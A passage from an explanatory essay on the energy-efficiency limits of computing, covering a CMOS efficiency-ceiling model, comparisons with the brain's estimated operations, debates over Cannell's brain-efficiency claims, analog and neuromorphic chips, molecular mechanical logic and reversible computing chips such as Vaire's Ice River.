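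E = kT × ln(4.6 × 10^26) ≈ 61 kT ≈ 2.5 × 10^-19 J

That is nearly 90 times the Landauer limit and well inside the range in the table. The best case of 3 × 10^-20 joules is only about 7 kT, at which one switch in 1,400 would go wrong. Correcting that many errors would probably use up the energy saved. But even the worst case is a hundredth of the roughly 10^-16 joules used by the most efficient gates today.

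*Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports a direct measurement of this trade-off in DRAM, the ordinary silicon memory that stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The researchers counted single electrons on the capacitors and found that erasure became less efficient as it became more reliable. The cells did not reach the Landauer limit even when erasure was extremely slow, because they could not start in thermal equilibrium.

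Conventional chips turn the whole barrier energy into heat because they discharge their transistors abruptly. Physics doesn't require this loss, and reversible designs try to recover the energy, but Ho and colleagues exclude them.

### Why wires use so much energy

Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but a wire's capacitance per unit length depends on its shape and surroundings, not its size. Ho and colleagues found that industry roadmaps put it at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. A modern chip contains kilometres of such wire. Sending one bit across the chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), four times as much energy as an FP16 operation.

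Their best case cuts the capacitance tenfold, which is very optimistic. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) gives the minimum for a pair of wires with nothing between them:

capacitance per metre = πε₀ ÷ ln(d/a)

Here ε₀ is a constant of nature, 8.85 × 10^-12 F/m, d is the distance between the wires and a is their radius. To reach 2 × 10^-11 F/m, the wires would have to be in a vacuum, about four radii apart. Ho and colleagues expect better insulators to reduce capacitance by no more than a factor of four.

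From the H100's power consumption, they inferred a typical wire length of about 240 nanometres per transistor, or five times the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistors' gates. If this ratio holds, the 38-nanometre pitch that the industry projects for 2037 would give wires of 190 nanometres. A pitch of 2.5 nanometres, based on theoretical estimates of the smallest possible transistor, would give wires of 12.5 nanometres.

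Voltage matters even more because the formula squares it, so going from 0.1 to 0.6 volts raises the energy 36-fold. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts. But circuits slow down at low voltage, so they leak for longer during each operation, and published studies of real circuits found that total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to control leakage and 0.3 to supply enough current.

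At the middle of every range, wires and switches each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, but the wires account for most of the uncertainty. Their energy varies by a factor of more than 500,000 between the best and worst cases, compared with 3,300 for the switches.

### Leakage and memory

Ho and colleagues leave out leakage because modern transistors leak very little. If each transistor in an H100 leaked 10 nanoamperes, as some older designs did, leakage alone would use 520 watts. For FinFETs, whose gates wrap around three sides of a raised silicon fin, the same calculation gives about 0.01 watts, compared with the roughly 3.4 watts an H100 running at the FP16 ceiling would use for its operations.

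Ignoring leakage is less safe at very low voltages. But according to Horowitz and colleagues, the most efficient level of leakage is 30% of switching power, and even that would lower the ceiling by only about a quarter, which is small compared with a factor of five.

The model's omission of memory is more serious. Its wire lengths cover only connections within an arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, while a 4-bit operation at the model's ceiling would take about 0.2 femtojoules. A chip would therefore have to perform more than 23,000 operations for every bit it read from DRAM to keep memory to half of its energy use. A whole computer would fall some way short of the ceiling, which applies only to arithmetic.

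### The result and the arithmetic

The random draws have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. About two thirds of them should therefore fall between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets its bounds two standard deviations either side of the mean, rounded to 1.6 × 10^14 and 10^17.

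The paper's table contains a mistake. Its inputs give these limits for wires alone:

- Best case: 1 ÷ (2 × 10^-11 × 12.5 × 10^-9 × 30 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J
- Worst case: 1 ÷ (2 × 10^-10 × 190 × 10^-9 × 3,000 × 0.6²) ≈ 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J

The paper gives 1.3 × 10^18 and 1.5 × 10^13, which are the results without squaring V. The mistake seems to affect only the table. A rough repeat of the random draws gives about 4.8 × 10^15 with V² and 2.3 × 10^15 with V, so the published ceiling almost certainly comes from the correct formula.

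(There are two smaller slips. The paper gives the Landauer limit at 300 K as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. Its formula for the minimum voltage also lacks a logarithm and would give 104 millivolts, not 36. Neither number enters the random draws.)

To compare the ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues convert it from FP4 to FP16 by dividing by 16, because a simple multiplier needs four times as many gates each time the length of the numbers doubles. The result is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, 207 times the H100's peak. In real chips, however, halving the number of bits has often only doubled the efficiency, as it did between 16 and 8 bits on the H100. If that were also true at the ceiling, the FP16 figure would be 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, about 840 times the H100's peak.

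### Comparing the ceiling with the brain

The table shows what a chip at the ceiling could do on 20 watts. The last three columns give the probability that the true ceiling is high enough to match each brain figure, assuming the uncertainty follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Precision | Ceiling (operations/J) | Operations/s on 20 W | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 | Brain at 10^18 |
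|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 9.4 × 10^16 | over 99% | 48% | 7% |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 97% | 18% | 1% |
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 5.9 × 10^15 | 86% | 4% | under 1% |

Conventional silicon will very likely be able to match the brain on 20 watts if the brain does 10^15 operations per second. If the brain does 10^17, silicon has an even chance provided 4 bits are enough, but Carlsmith's estimates assume 8-bit operations, and at 8 bits silicon's ceiling is probably about four times too low. If the brain does 10^18, the figure behind the popular million-fold claim, silicon falls short by a factor of 11 at 4 bits and 43 at 8 bits, so matching the brain will almost certainly take some other technology.

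### When growth would reach the ceiling

Nvidia's Rubin peaks at 15.2 × 10^12 operations per joule at 4-bit precision and half that at 8-bit. The dates below are projected from 2026 at a constant rate of improvement.

| Precision | Room above Rubin | Doublings | At 2.06 years each | At 2.6 years | At 3.0 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 309-fold | 8.3 | 2043 | 2048 | 2051 |
| 8-bit | 155-fold | 7.3 | 2041 | 2045 | 2048 |

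The three-year column is the most suitable because Epoch AI's three-year doubling time and the ceiling are both for a fixed precision. At that rate, the date moves by seven years if the ceiling is one standard deviation higher or lower.

Gains in performance per watt will probably slow gradually as conventional silicon approaches its ceiling. Reaching that ceiling depends on lower voltages, shorter wires and simpler control circuits, and each gets harder to improve as it nears its own limit.

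### What the industry plans to build

The 38-nanometre gate pitch comes from the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the roadmap that overestimated clock speeds. That edition also projects that the voltage will stay at 0.6 volts and that wire capacitance will not fall for 15 years. The latest issue listed on IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* is a 2025 update. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers, published a newer roadmap of its own in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, that roadmap runs to 2038, and imec expects the gate pitch to stay at 42 nanometres for several generations and then fall to 39.

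Wires five times as long as a 39-nanometre pitch would measure 195 nanometres, slightly longer than the worst case in Ho and colleagues' model. With today's capacitance, 0.6 volts and the middle of the range for the number of wires and switches, the energy per operation is:

- One wire: 2 × 10^-10 × 195 × 10^-9 × 0.6² ≈ 1.4 × 10^-17 J
- 300 wires: 4.2 × 10^-15 J
- 300 switches at 10^-18 J each: 0.3 × 10^-15 J
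- Total: 4.5 × 10^-15 J, or 2.2 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule

This is about 15 times Rubin's efficiency, or four doublings, which would take 8 to 12 years at recent rates. At 8 bits, the efficiency would be a quarter as high, 5.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, barely above the 5 × 10^13 needed to match the central estimate for the brain on 20 watts. Under the industry's plans, then, silicon would match the brain only if memory, cooling and idle time used no energy.

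The calculation is sensitive to the number of wires, which could be ten times higher or lower. It may also overestimate their length. Imec expects chipmakers to stack CMOS's two types of transistor on top of each other, starting with the generation it calls 0.7 nanometres. Stacking packs more logic into the same area and should shorten many of the wires, even if the gate pitch hardly changes.

Announced manufacturing processes also point to slow progress. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, plans to start commercial production of its A14 process in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum* (2026) says that A13 will follow in 2029 and make chips 6% smaller than A14. An improved version of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, due in 2028, will use 8 to 10% less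 power than its predecessor. That would raise operations per joule by about 10%, the same as three or four months of growth at 40% a year. Refinements like these bring smaller gains than a new generation does, so they understate the overall pace. But much of any future gain will have to come from chip design.

There is more room to reduce voltage than size. Lammers, in *Semiconductor Digest*, reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre transistors work especially well below 0.6 volts, so the top of Ho and colleagues' voltage range is already practical. Lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.3 volts would cut the energy used in wires by a factor of four. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* argues that going below 0.3 volts at an acceptable speed will take a "revolutionary new transistor".

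The US government programme Energy Efficiency Scaling over 2 Decades aims to make microelectronics 1,000 times as efficient, doubling efficiency every two years (Kaarsberg, 2024). A 1,000-fold improvement on the H100 would be about five times the median ceiling at FP16. Under Ho and colleagues' distribution, conventional CMOS has about a 16% chance of reaching that level.

### Is the brain near the same limit?

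Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already close to the limit for its kind of computer, one that erases information and doesn't recover the energy. If he is right, conventional machines can match the brain's efficiency but not go far beyond it. He estimates the minimum energy for the brain's work as follows:

1. **Bits.** An energy of 0.02 electronvolts (eV), about the Landauer limit, gives an error rate near one half. Useful reliability takes between 0.1 and 1 eV, or up to 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.
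2. **Wiring.** He treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses one bit's worth of energy to pass a signal on. That gives roughly 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre. For about a billion metres of nerve fibres carrying 10 bits a second, the total is 1 watt.
3. **Synapses.** The random variation in a count of *n* charged particles is about √*n*, so a signal accurate to one part in 256 (8 bits) needs roughly 256² ≈ 65,000 of them. Cannell rounds this to 100,000, at about 0.1 eV each. For 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

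He compares this minimum of 1 to 2 watts with a 10-watt budget for the brain and concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit. He thinks GPUs are close to their limit too. Citing work by Ralph Cavin and colleagues, he expects a GPU at the end of scaling to have 100 times as many transistors per unit area as one from 2021, but to be only about three times as energy-efficient.

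That last forecast is a poor guide to operations per joule. Rubin is already 2.7 times as efficient as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, and the H100 came out after 2021. Nvidia achieved this partly by devoting more of the chip to 8-bit arithmetic, so Cannell could answer that he meant the energy needed for the same logic. But forecasts of when machines will match the brain also include such design gains.

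#### The objection to the wire estimate

The main objection, made by a physicist in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, is that a wire doesn't pass a bit from tile to tile. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost together, because an electrical signal can travel a centimetre or more in that time. Neighbouring parts of the wire never hold different values, so no information is lost along the way and the Landauer limit does not apply to each nanometre.

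On this account, the loss depends on capacitance and the square of the voltage. Wires run at about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough for a signal to stand out from the noise in the wire. The voltage is therefore about 700 times higher than the signal requires, which makes the energy loss about 500,000 times greater.

Cannell had pointed out that his estimate, 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, matches real chips. But the ordinary formula matches them too:

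2 × 10^-10 F/m × 10^-3 m × (0.7 V)² ≈ 100 femtojoules

The agreement therefore doesn't favour Cannell's theory. One commenter also says that he misread the papers the tiles come from. Cavin and his colleague Victor Zhirnov used tiles to model very short wires that deliver each switch's output to about four neighbours, and used the capacitance formula for long wires.

Nobody yet knows how to build chips that take advantage of the difference. Every transistor would either need a tiny converter to raise the voltage where the wire arrives or have to be replaced by a device that switches at a few millivolts. The physicist lists several candidates, such as microscopic mechanical relays and pairs of piezoelectric blocks, which change shape under a voltage and produce one when squeezed. All seem sound in principle, but he doubts they will reach commercial chips soon. An IBM group that worked on the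 piezoelectric version appears to have given up.

#### The objection to "thermodynamic"

DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, makes a broader objection in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. It also allows a computer to recover most of the energy used to make a bit reliable. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to discard at most 16 bits, which requires about 0.3 eV, while Cannell's figure for the analog version is about 6,000 eV. DaemonicSigil concludes that Cannell has described an engineering difficulty rather than a physical limit.

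#### Cannell's replies

Cannell accepted part of this. He said he should be more careful to write "limits for conventional computation", and he regretted calling the wire limit fundamental. He now describes it as a trade-off in which wires can use less energy per millimetre if they are thicker or slower. He suggests that carbon nanotubes might use a thousandth as much as his original figure. He also points out that reversible computers may never be practical at room temperature.

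He still thinks it is significant that brains and chips use similar amounts of energy to send a bit over a given distance. By his figures, the thinnest nerve fibres use about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, similar to copper wires on a chip, and insulated ones use about 5 × 10^-21, similar to coaxial cable. Evolution and engineering reached these values independently, with quite different materials.

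This is only weak evidence of a hard limit, because there is a simpler explanation. Neurons and transistors both control a current by raising and lowering an energy barrier against charged particles, so both need a voltage several times larger than kT/q (about 26 millivolts). A switch that worked differently might be able to use a lower voltage.

Carlsmith consulted physicists Jess Riedel and David Wolpert. Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). Wolpert sees the brain's massive energy consumption as a reason to presume that evolution has optimised it heavily (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). They can both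 be right, since the brain could be well optimised given what cells can build and still be far from the physical limit.

Cannell's conclusion about the brain holds up better than his argument about wires. He puts the minimum energy for an 8-bit synaptic operation at about 10^-15 joules. Using a different method, Ho and colleagues arrive at an efficiency ceiling that implies a minimum of 0.85 × 10^-15 joules for an 8-bit digital operation. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules on each, about 24 times the digital minimum. That is a little more than the order of magnitude Cannell claims, but far less than the factor of about a million in Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of the distance to the thermodynamic limit, which Cannell was disputing. Yudkowsky's figure is also reasonable when measured against the Landauer limit, because 20 watts allows about 7 million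 bit erasures for each of those operations.

These conclusions depend on the estimate of how many operations the brain performs. At 10^13 operations per second, the brain would use about 2,400 times the minimum energy per operation for conventional silicon, and machines could become far more efficient than the brain without exotic technology.

### Silicon outside the model

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies to digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic apart. Chips that combine the two could save a great deal of energy. If a program reads an 8-bit weight from DRAM at 5 picojoules per bit and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, memory access alone uses 20 picojoules per operation. At 10^15 operations per second, that would take 20 kilowatts, however efficient the arithmetic became. Data centres spread this energy use over many users, but a robot serving only itself would have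 to supply all of it, so it would gain the most from a different design.

#### Analog computing in memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a device where a row wire crosses a column wire. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up in each column. The grid therefore multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the weights.

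Precision is the main difficulty. Because random noise grows as √*n*, each extra bit of accuracy needs about four times as many electrons, and the chip also needs converters to turn the currents back into digital numbers. Cannell collected measured and predicted values for analog designs and found that most used about 10^-14 joules per operation at less than 8 bits, while the best used about 10^-15 at less than 4 bits. The typical design is 13 times as efficient as Rubin's 8-bit peak. At that efficiency, 20 watts would supply 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the central estimate for the brain.

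Complete chips have been less efficient. In 2023, IBM researchers reported 9.76 trillion 8-bit operations per joule from a 64-core analog chip, about a tenth of Cannell's typical value and only 1.3 times Rubin's peak. They used a much older manufacturing process than Nvidia does, so a newer version might do better.

In 2025, a team at Peking University made progress on the precision of analog chips, using them to solve equations with 16-by-16 matrices. Repeated corrections brought the answers to a measured accuracy of 24 bits. The team calculated that the method could be 100 times as energy-efficient as digital processors, but this figure is a projection from very small problems.

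#### Digital and neuromorphic chips

Digital chips can also put memory next to arithmetic. IBM's NorthPole, described in 2023, classified 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a 2017 GPU made with a similar process. Newer GPUs have narrowed the gap. NorthPole is efficient because it keeps everything in 224 megabytes of memory on the chip. If matching a brain takes 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, holding that much data would take almost 450,000 NorthPole chips.

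Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons more closely. Their units exchange brief signals only when there is information to pass on, so inactive units use little energy. Intel said in 2024 that Hala Point, a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, exceeded 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about twice Rubin's peak. But Intel's test used a network in which most units were inactive at any moment. A program that keeps most units busy would benefit much less.

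Ho and colleagues estimate that the minimum energy per operation in CMOS is about 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, cites them for a floor of about 100 femtojoules, and argues for neuromorphic chips partly because CMOS is nearing that floor. Rubin already uses less than that, at 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. The case for neuromorphic chips is stronger when it rests on the energy spent moving data, which better arithmetic circuits don't reduce.

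## Molecular-scale and reversible computing

In theory, molecular machines could compute with a tiny fraction of the energy that even ideal conventional silicon would need, but nobody has built a molecular computer nearly as efficient as an ordinary chip. The most promising working device is a small reversible silicon chip from 2025, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

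### Feynman's hundred-billion-fold gain

In 1985 a transistor needed at least a billion times the thermal energy kT to switch, and perhaps ten billion. Feynman (1985) argued in *The Computing Machines in the Future* that a switch made of three or four atoms could use about 10^11 times less energy.

That works out at 0.01 to 0.1 kT per switch. The Landauer limit is 0.69 kT for each bit erased, so the estimate only makes sense for a computer that avoids erasing bits. It also assumes that engineers can store each bit in a single atom and that the computer has enough time, because the energy lost in driving a calculation forward is inversely proportional to the time allowed for it.

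Feynman's estimate of the possible gain was much lower for ordinary, irreversible computers, which erase bits. A barrier of about 80 kT is enough to stop heat from flipping a switch by accident, and from this he estimated a possible gain of 10^7 or more. He expected engineers to go on using irreversible gates "for a very long time and perhaps forever".

(The lecture gives the chance of an accidental flip as 10^-43. In fact e^-80 is about 2 × 10^-35. The conclusion survives, because a billion transistors switching 10^10 times a second for 30 years would still have only about a one in five million chance of a single error.)

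Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour rose about 4 × 10^4-fold between 1985 and 2009. They compared this with Feynman's full 10^11-fold potential gain, which left room for a further 2.5-million-fold improvement. Irreversible machines could gain only 10^7-fold in total, which left them room for a further 250-fold. Both comparisons are rough because Koomey counted computations by whole computers, while Feynman counted switches. But the energy of a single switch gives a figure similar to the 250-fold one, since the most efficient gates now use about 10^-16 joules, or 24,000 kT, which is 300 times Feynman's 80 kT.

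DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues estimate that current computers use 100 to 10,000 times kT of energy per operation, and see this as a reason to expect efficiency gains to slow soon. A forecaster who says efficiency can still improve by a factor of 10^11 is therefore assuming atom-sized reversible machines, whether or not they say so.

### A molecule that conducts one way

In 1974 Arieh Aviram and Mark Ratner proposed a rectifier, or diode, made from one molecule. One end of the molecule gives up electrons easily, the other end accepts them easily, and an insulating bridge separates the two. A small voltage in one direction lines up the energy levels so that electrons can cross, while the opposite direction needs a larger voltage.

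Diodes alone can do some logic. If two inputs each feed the same output wire through a diode, the output is high when either input is high, which makes an OR gate. But diodes can't turn a 1 into a 0, and the signal gets weaker at every stage, so a computer also needs something that amplifies. Aviram and Ratner calculated how current through the molecule would vary with voltage, but not the energy or speed of a logic operation.

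Researchers have since made single-molecule diodes and switches. In 2015 a team from Columbia University and Berkeley made a diode that passed over 200 times as much current in one direction as in the other, at 0.37 volts. They used a symmetrical molecule between unequal electrodes, so the mechanism differed from Aviram and Ratner's. In 2016 a team at Peking University reported a molecule between graphene contacts that light could switch on and off more than a hundred times. Neither experiment gives a useful figure for energy per logic operation, because the equipment around the molecule uses far more energy than the molecule does.

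### Drexler's rod logic

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a mechanical computer with sliding rods a few atoms thick, each carrying small knobs. An input rod slides by about a nanometre, which moves one of its knobs into or out of the path of a knob on a crossing rod. The clock then pulls the crossing rod, which slides unless a knob blocks it. The crossing rod's position is the result, and it can block or release other rods in the next step.

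Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* summarises the calculated performance of a complete processor:

- a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers (small memories) in a cube 400 nanometres across
- a clock speed of about 1 gigahertz
- 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle
- 60 nanowatts in total

The gates account for only 13 of the 60 nanowatts. If the registers use the rest, each register uses about 4.7 × 10^-21 joules per cycle, or 1.6 times the Landauer limit. Erasing bits would then be the main use of energy, so improving the gates would save little.

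The rod-logic processor would execute about 10^16 instructions per joule, or 2 × 10^17 instructions a second on 20 watts. That is only about twice the number of 4-bit operations that conventional silicon could perform on the same power at its efficiency limit. But the comparison understates rod logic's efficiency, because each instruction uses a general-purpose processor with a million gates, while the silicon figure assumes arithmetic circuits alone. Freitas also cites a suggestion by Merkle that nearly reversible operation could cut energy use by another factor of 100 or more, at a slower clock speed.

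Nobody has built a rod-logic gate, so its energy use has only been calculated, and it is not surprising that the estimates have changed a great deal. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules*, gave about 10^-21 joules per operation for Drexler's design, nearly 80 times the later figure.

### Links and rotary joints

A simpler mechanical design needs only stiff links and the joints that connect them. Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, build all their logic from two mechanisms:

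- **A lock** has two halves, each free to swing from 0 to 1. A connecting link makes it impossible for both to be at 1, so moving either half locks the other.
- **A balance** is a bar that the clock pushes at its centre. If a lock holds one end still, the other end moves.

Each bit has two input links, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. A basic logic operation goes like this:

1. One of the input links moves and locks one side of the mechanism.
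2. The clock pushes the balance, and only its free end moves.
3. That end moves an output link, which sets a lock in the next stage.

In a NAND gate, a chain of balances and locks directs the clock's push to the "0" output if both inputs are 1, and to the "1" output otherwise. Any other logic circuit can be made from NAND gates. If the clock runs backwards, the parts retrace their movements and the inputs reappear, so the machine can operate reversibly.

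The energy estimate depends on friction in the joints. In *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) simulated a hypothetical joint in which a rotor turns on single chemical bonds in a diamond-like housing. They found a drag coefficient of 2 × 10^-35 kg m²/s. For ten joints that each turn through one radian, the energy lost multiplied by the time taken is about 2 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. At 100 megahertz, one operation of a lock would lose roughly 2.4 × 10^-26 joules.

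| Switch or gate | Energy per operation (J) | Compared with the Landauer limit | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best silicon gates | 10^-16 | 35,000 times more | gigahertz | billions on a chip |
| Rod logic | 1.3 × 10^-23 | 220 times less | 1 GHz | calculated |
| Lock with rotary joints | 2.4 × 10^-26 | 120,000 times less | 100 MHz | calculated |

The last figure covers only friction. If an 8-bit operation used 1,000 locks, their friction would dissipate 2.4 × 10^-23 joules, but discarding 16 bits along the way would dissipate at least 4.6 × 10^-20 joules, about 2,000 times as much. The clock mechanism would also lose energy, and interactions between neighbouring joints might too. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that a computer could take full advantage of the low friction only if it avoided these other losses.

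They had no working system when they published, but they estimate that ordinary micromachining could fit a mechanical version of the Intel 4004, a processor with about 2,200 transistors, on a chip 2.8 centimetres square. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) simulated their own molecular gates in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, and regard the large size and mass of mechanical logic as its main drawback.

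### Why slow charging saves energy

Reversible computing also works with ordinary transistors. A conventional chip turns CV² of energy into heat each time it charges and discharges a wire, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the supply voltage. It loses half during charging, however low the resistance, because a transistor connects the wire directly to a supply at the full voltage. The other half is stored on the wire and becomes heat when the wire discharges.

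Feynman compared this to filling a tank by pouring water in from the top. The first water falls a long way and wastes its energy. If the supply starts level with the water and rises with it, the water hardly falls at all. The electrical equivalent is a supply whose voltage rises gradually over a time T, through a resistance R:

current = CV ÷ T

heat = current² × R × T = CV² × (RC ÷ T)

RC is the circuit's natural charging time. If it is 10 picoseconds and the voltage takes a nanosecond to rise, the heat is 1% of CV². The usual loss is 50% of CV², so slow charging cuts the heat 50-fold in this case. The formula applies to wires as well as transistors. Slow charging is therefore one of the few ways to reduce the energy used in a chip's wiring without shortening the wires or lowering the voltage.

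The chip also has to recover the stored energy. The power supply is usually a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth between the chip's capacitance and an inductor (a coil). The same oscillation serves as the clock.

#### Keeping the information

To discharge a wire gradually, the supply must start at the wire's voltage, so the circuit needs a record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If the computer has discarded that record, it can only discharge the wire abruptly. A reversible chip therefore needs logic that preserves its inputs.

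Feynman illustrates reversible computing with a gate that has three inputs, A, B and C. A and B pass through unchanged, while C flips if A and B are both 1. If C starts at 1, the third output is the NAND of A and B. Running the result through a second copy of the gate restores the original three bits, so no information is lost. Because such gates exist, Bennett and Landauer concluded in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985) that a logic step seems to require no minimum energy.

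A reversible program accumulates intermediate results that it cannot simply erase. One solution is to copy the answer and run the computation backwards, which takes about twice as many steps but needs memory for every intermediate result. Using less memory takes more steps. Feynman described a general method that turns a program of 2^n steps into one of 3^n, so a million-step program (n = 20) would need about 3.5 billion steps. He called the method very inefficient, and programs designed to be reversible can do much better.

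#### The limit set by leakage

Slowing a chip down gives its transistors more time to leak. If I_on is the current through a transistor that is on and I_off the leakage when it is off, the two losses together are roughly:

energy = CV² × (RC ÷ T) + I_off × V × T

A longer T reduces the first term and increases the second. If R is taken as V ÷ I_on, the minimum of their sum is 2CV² ÷ √(I_on ÷ I_off). For a transistor whose on-current is a million times its off-current, this is 0.2% of CV², or 1/250 of the usual loss of ½CV². The minimum occurs when T is 1,000 times RC.

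Low voltages remove much of this benefit. Frank (2005), in *The Future of Computing*, points out that the on/off ratio cannot exceed e^(qV/kT) in any transistor, including those made of nanotubes or molecules. At 0.2 volts and room temperature, the ratio is at most about 2,300, and loss can be reduced at most 12-fold.

### What slowness costs

If the energy per operation falls in proportion to the clock speed, a chip running three times slower draws nine times less power. Three such chips do the original amount of work for a third of the power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, gives a similar example in an interview with FirstPrinciples, with half the clock speed and a quarter of the power. (She speaks of a quarter of the "energy", but the energy per operation falls only by half.)

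AI is a good candidate for trading speed for energy efficiency because much of its work runs in parallel. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), slower chips also give off less heat, so engineers could pack them more closely and shorten the distances that data travels.

However, doubling the hardware at Colossus 2 to halve its electricity bill would cost about $36 billion and save about $2 billion over five years. For a data centre that can buy enough power, reversible chips make sense only if they slow down very little or become much cheaper than conventional ones.

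A robot whose computer has to run on 20 watts is a better application for reversible computing. Nvidia's Rubin chip performs about 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second at its peak and draws 2,300 watts. Slowed to 10^15 operations a second, at the same energy per operation, it would draw 131 watts. If a reversible chip of the same size matched Rubin's efficiency at full speed, and its losses fell in proportion to its clock speed, it would need only 7.5 watts at the lower speed. This estimate ignores leakage, memory and the energy lost in the resonator, and no such chip exists. The robot would need only one chip, so the extra cost of slow hardware would matter much less.

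### Reversible chips that engineers have tested

Engineers have been recovering energy on test chips for decades. *Energy-Efficient GHz-Class Charge-Recovery Logic* (2007) describes a chip that recovered 60% of its charge at 850 megahertz. In simulations, a 16-bit multiplier of the same type was five times as energy-efficient as a conventional one, but took three times as long to produce each result. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has since developed a family of circuits that in theory charge only gradually, and has made a test chip.

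Simulations predict larger energy savings than anyone has measured. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated a roughly tenfold reduction in switching energy for a 32-nanometre process, and noted that designers lacked automated tools for such circuits. Michael Frank, who worked on reversible computing at Sandia before joining Vaire, has defended a claimed 4,000-fold saving. In a forum comment posted as mikepfrank, he said that the figure came from analysis and detailed simulations, and that the quality of the resonator limits the savings in practice.

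A resonator with quality factor Q loses a fraction 2π/Q of its energy in each cycle. To lose only 1%, it needs a Q of about 630, but coils made on silicon chips typically have a Q of 10 to 20. Coils outside the chip can have a higher Q, but they take up space and have to be connected to the chip.

#### Ice River

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic and a resonant power supply on one piece of silicon. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank said it was the first chip to do so. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation.

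According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, the chip's energy-recovery factor was 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, at a data rate of 500 megahertz. If the factor is the ratio of conventional to actual energy, the adder saved 29%, which agrees with Science News, and the capacitors saved 44%. The capacitors do no logic, so the adder is the better guide. (The dates don't agree, since Quantum Zeitgeist puts the announcement in March 2025.)

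Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire's simulations had predicted energy savings of 50% before the chip arrived. Earley told Clarke that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, using only adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row. In May, Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that initial tests showed it could halve the electricity used by many computations, and noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

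A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of growth at 40% a year. The test compared small circuits made with a 22-nanometre process, which is more than a decade behind the one used for AI chips. It shows that energy recovery in ordinary silicon can save more energy than its overheads use, but not that a reversible chip can compete with Rubin.

In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. The news on Vaire's site up to September 2026 includes profiles and interviews but no measurements from a second chip. The start-up believes that all computation will be reversible within 15 years and, according to AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, claims to have a path to production chips this decade. Outside engineers are more cautious. Erik DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible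 chip than anyone before it but still had a challenge ahead. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

### Nanotubes, thin sheets and DNA

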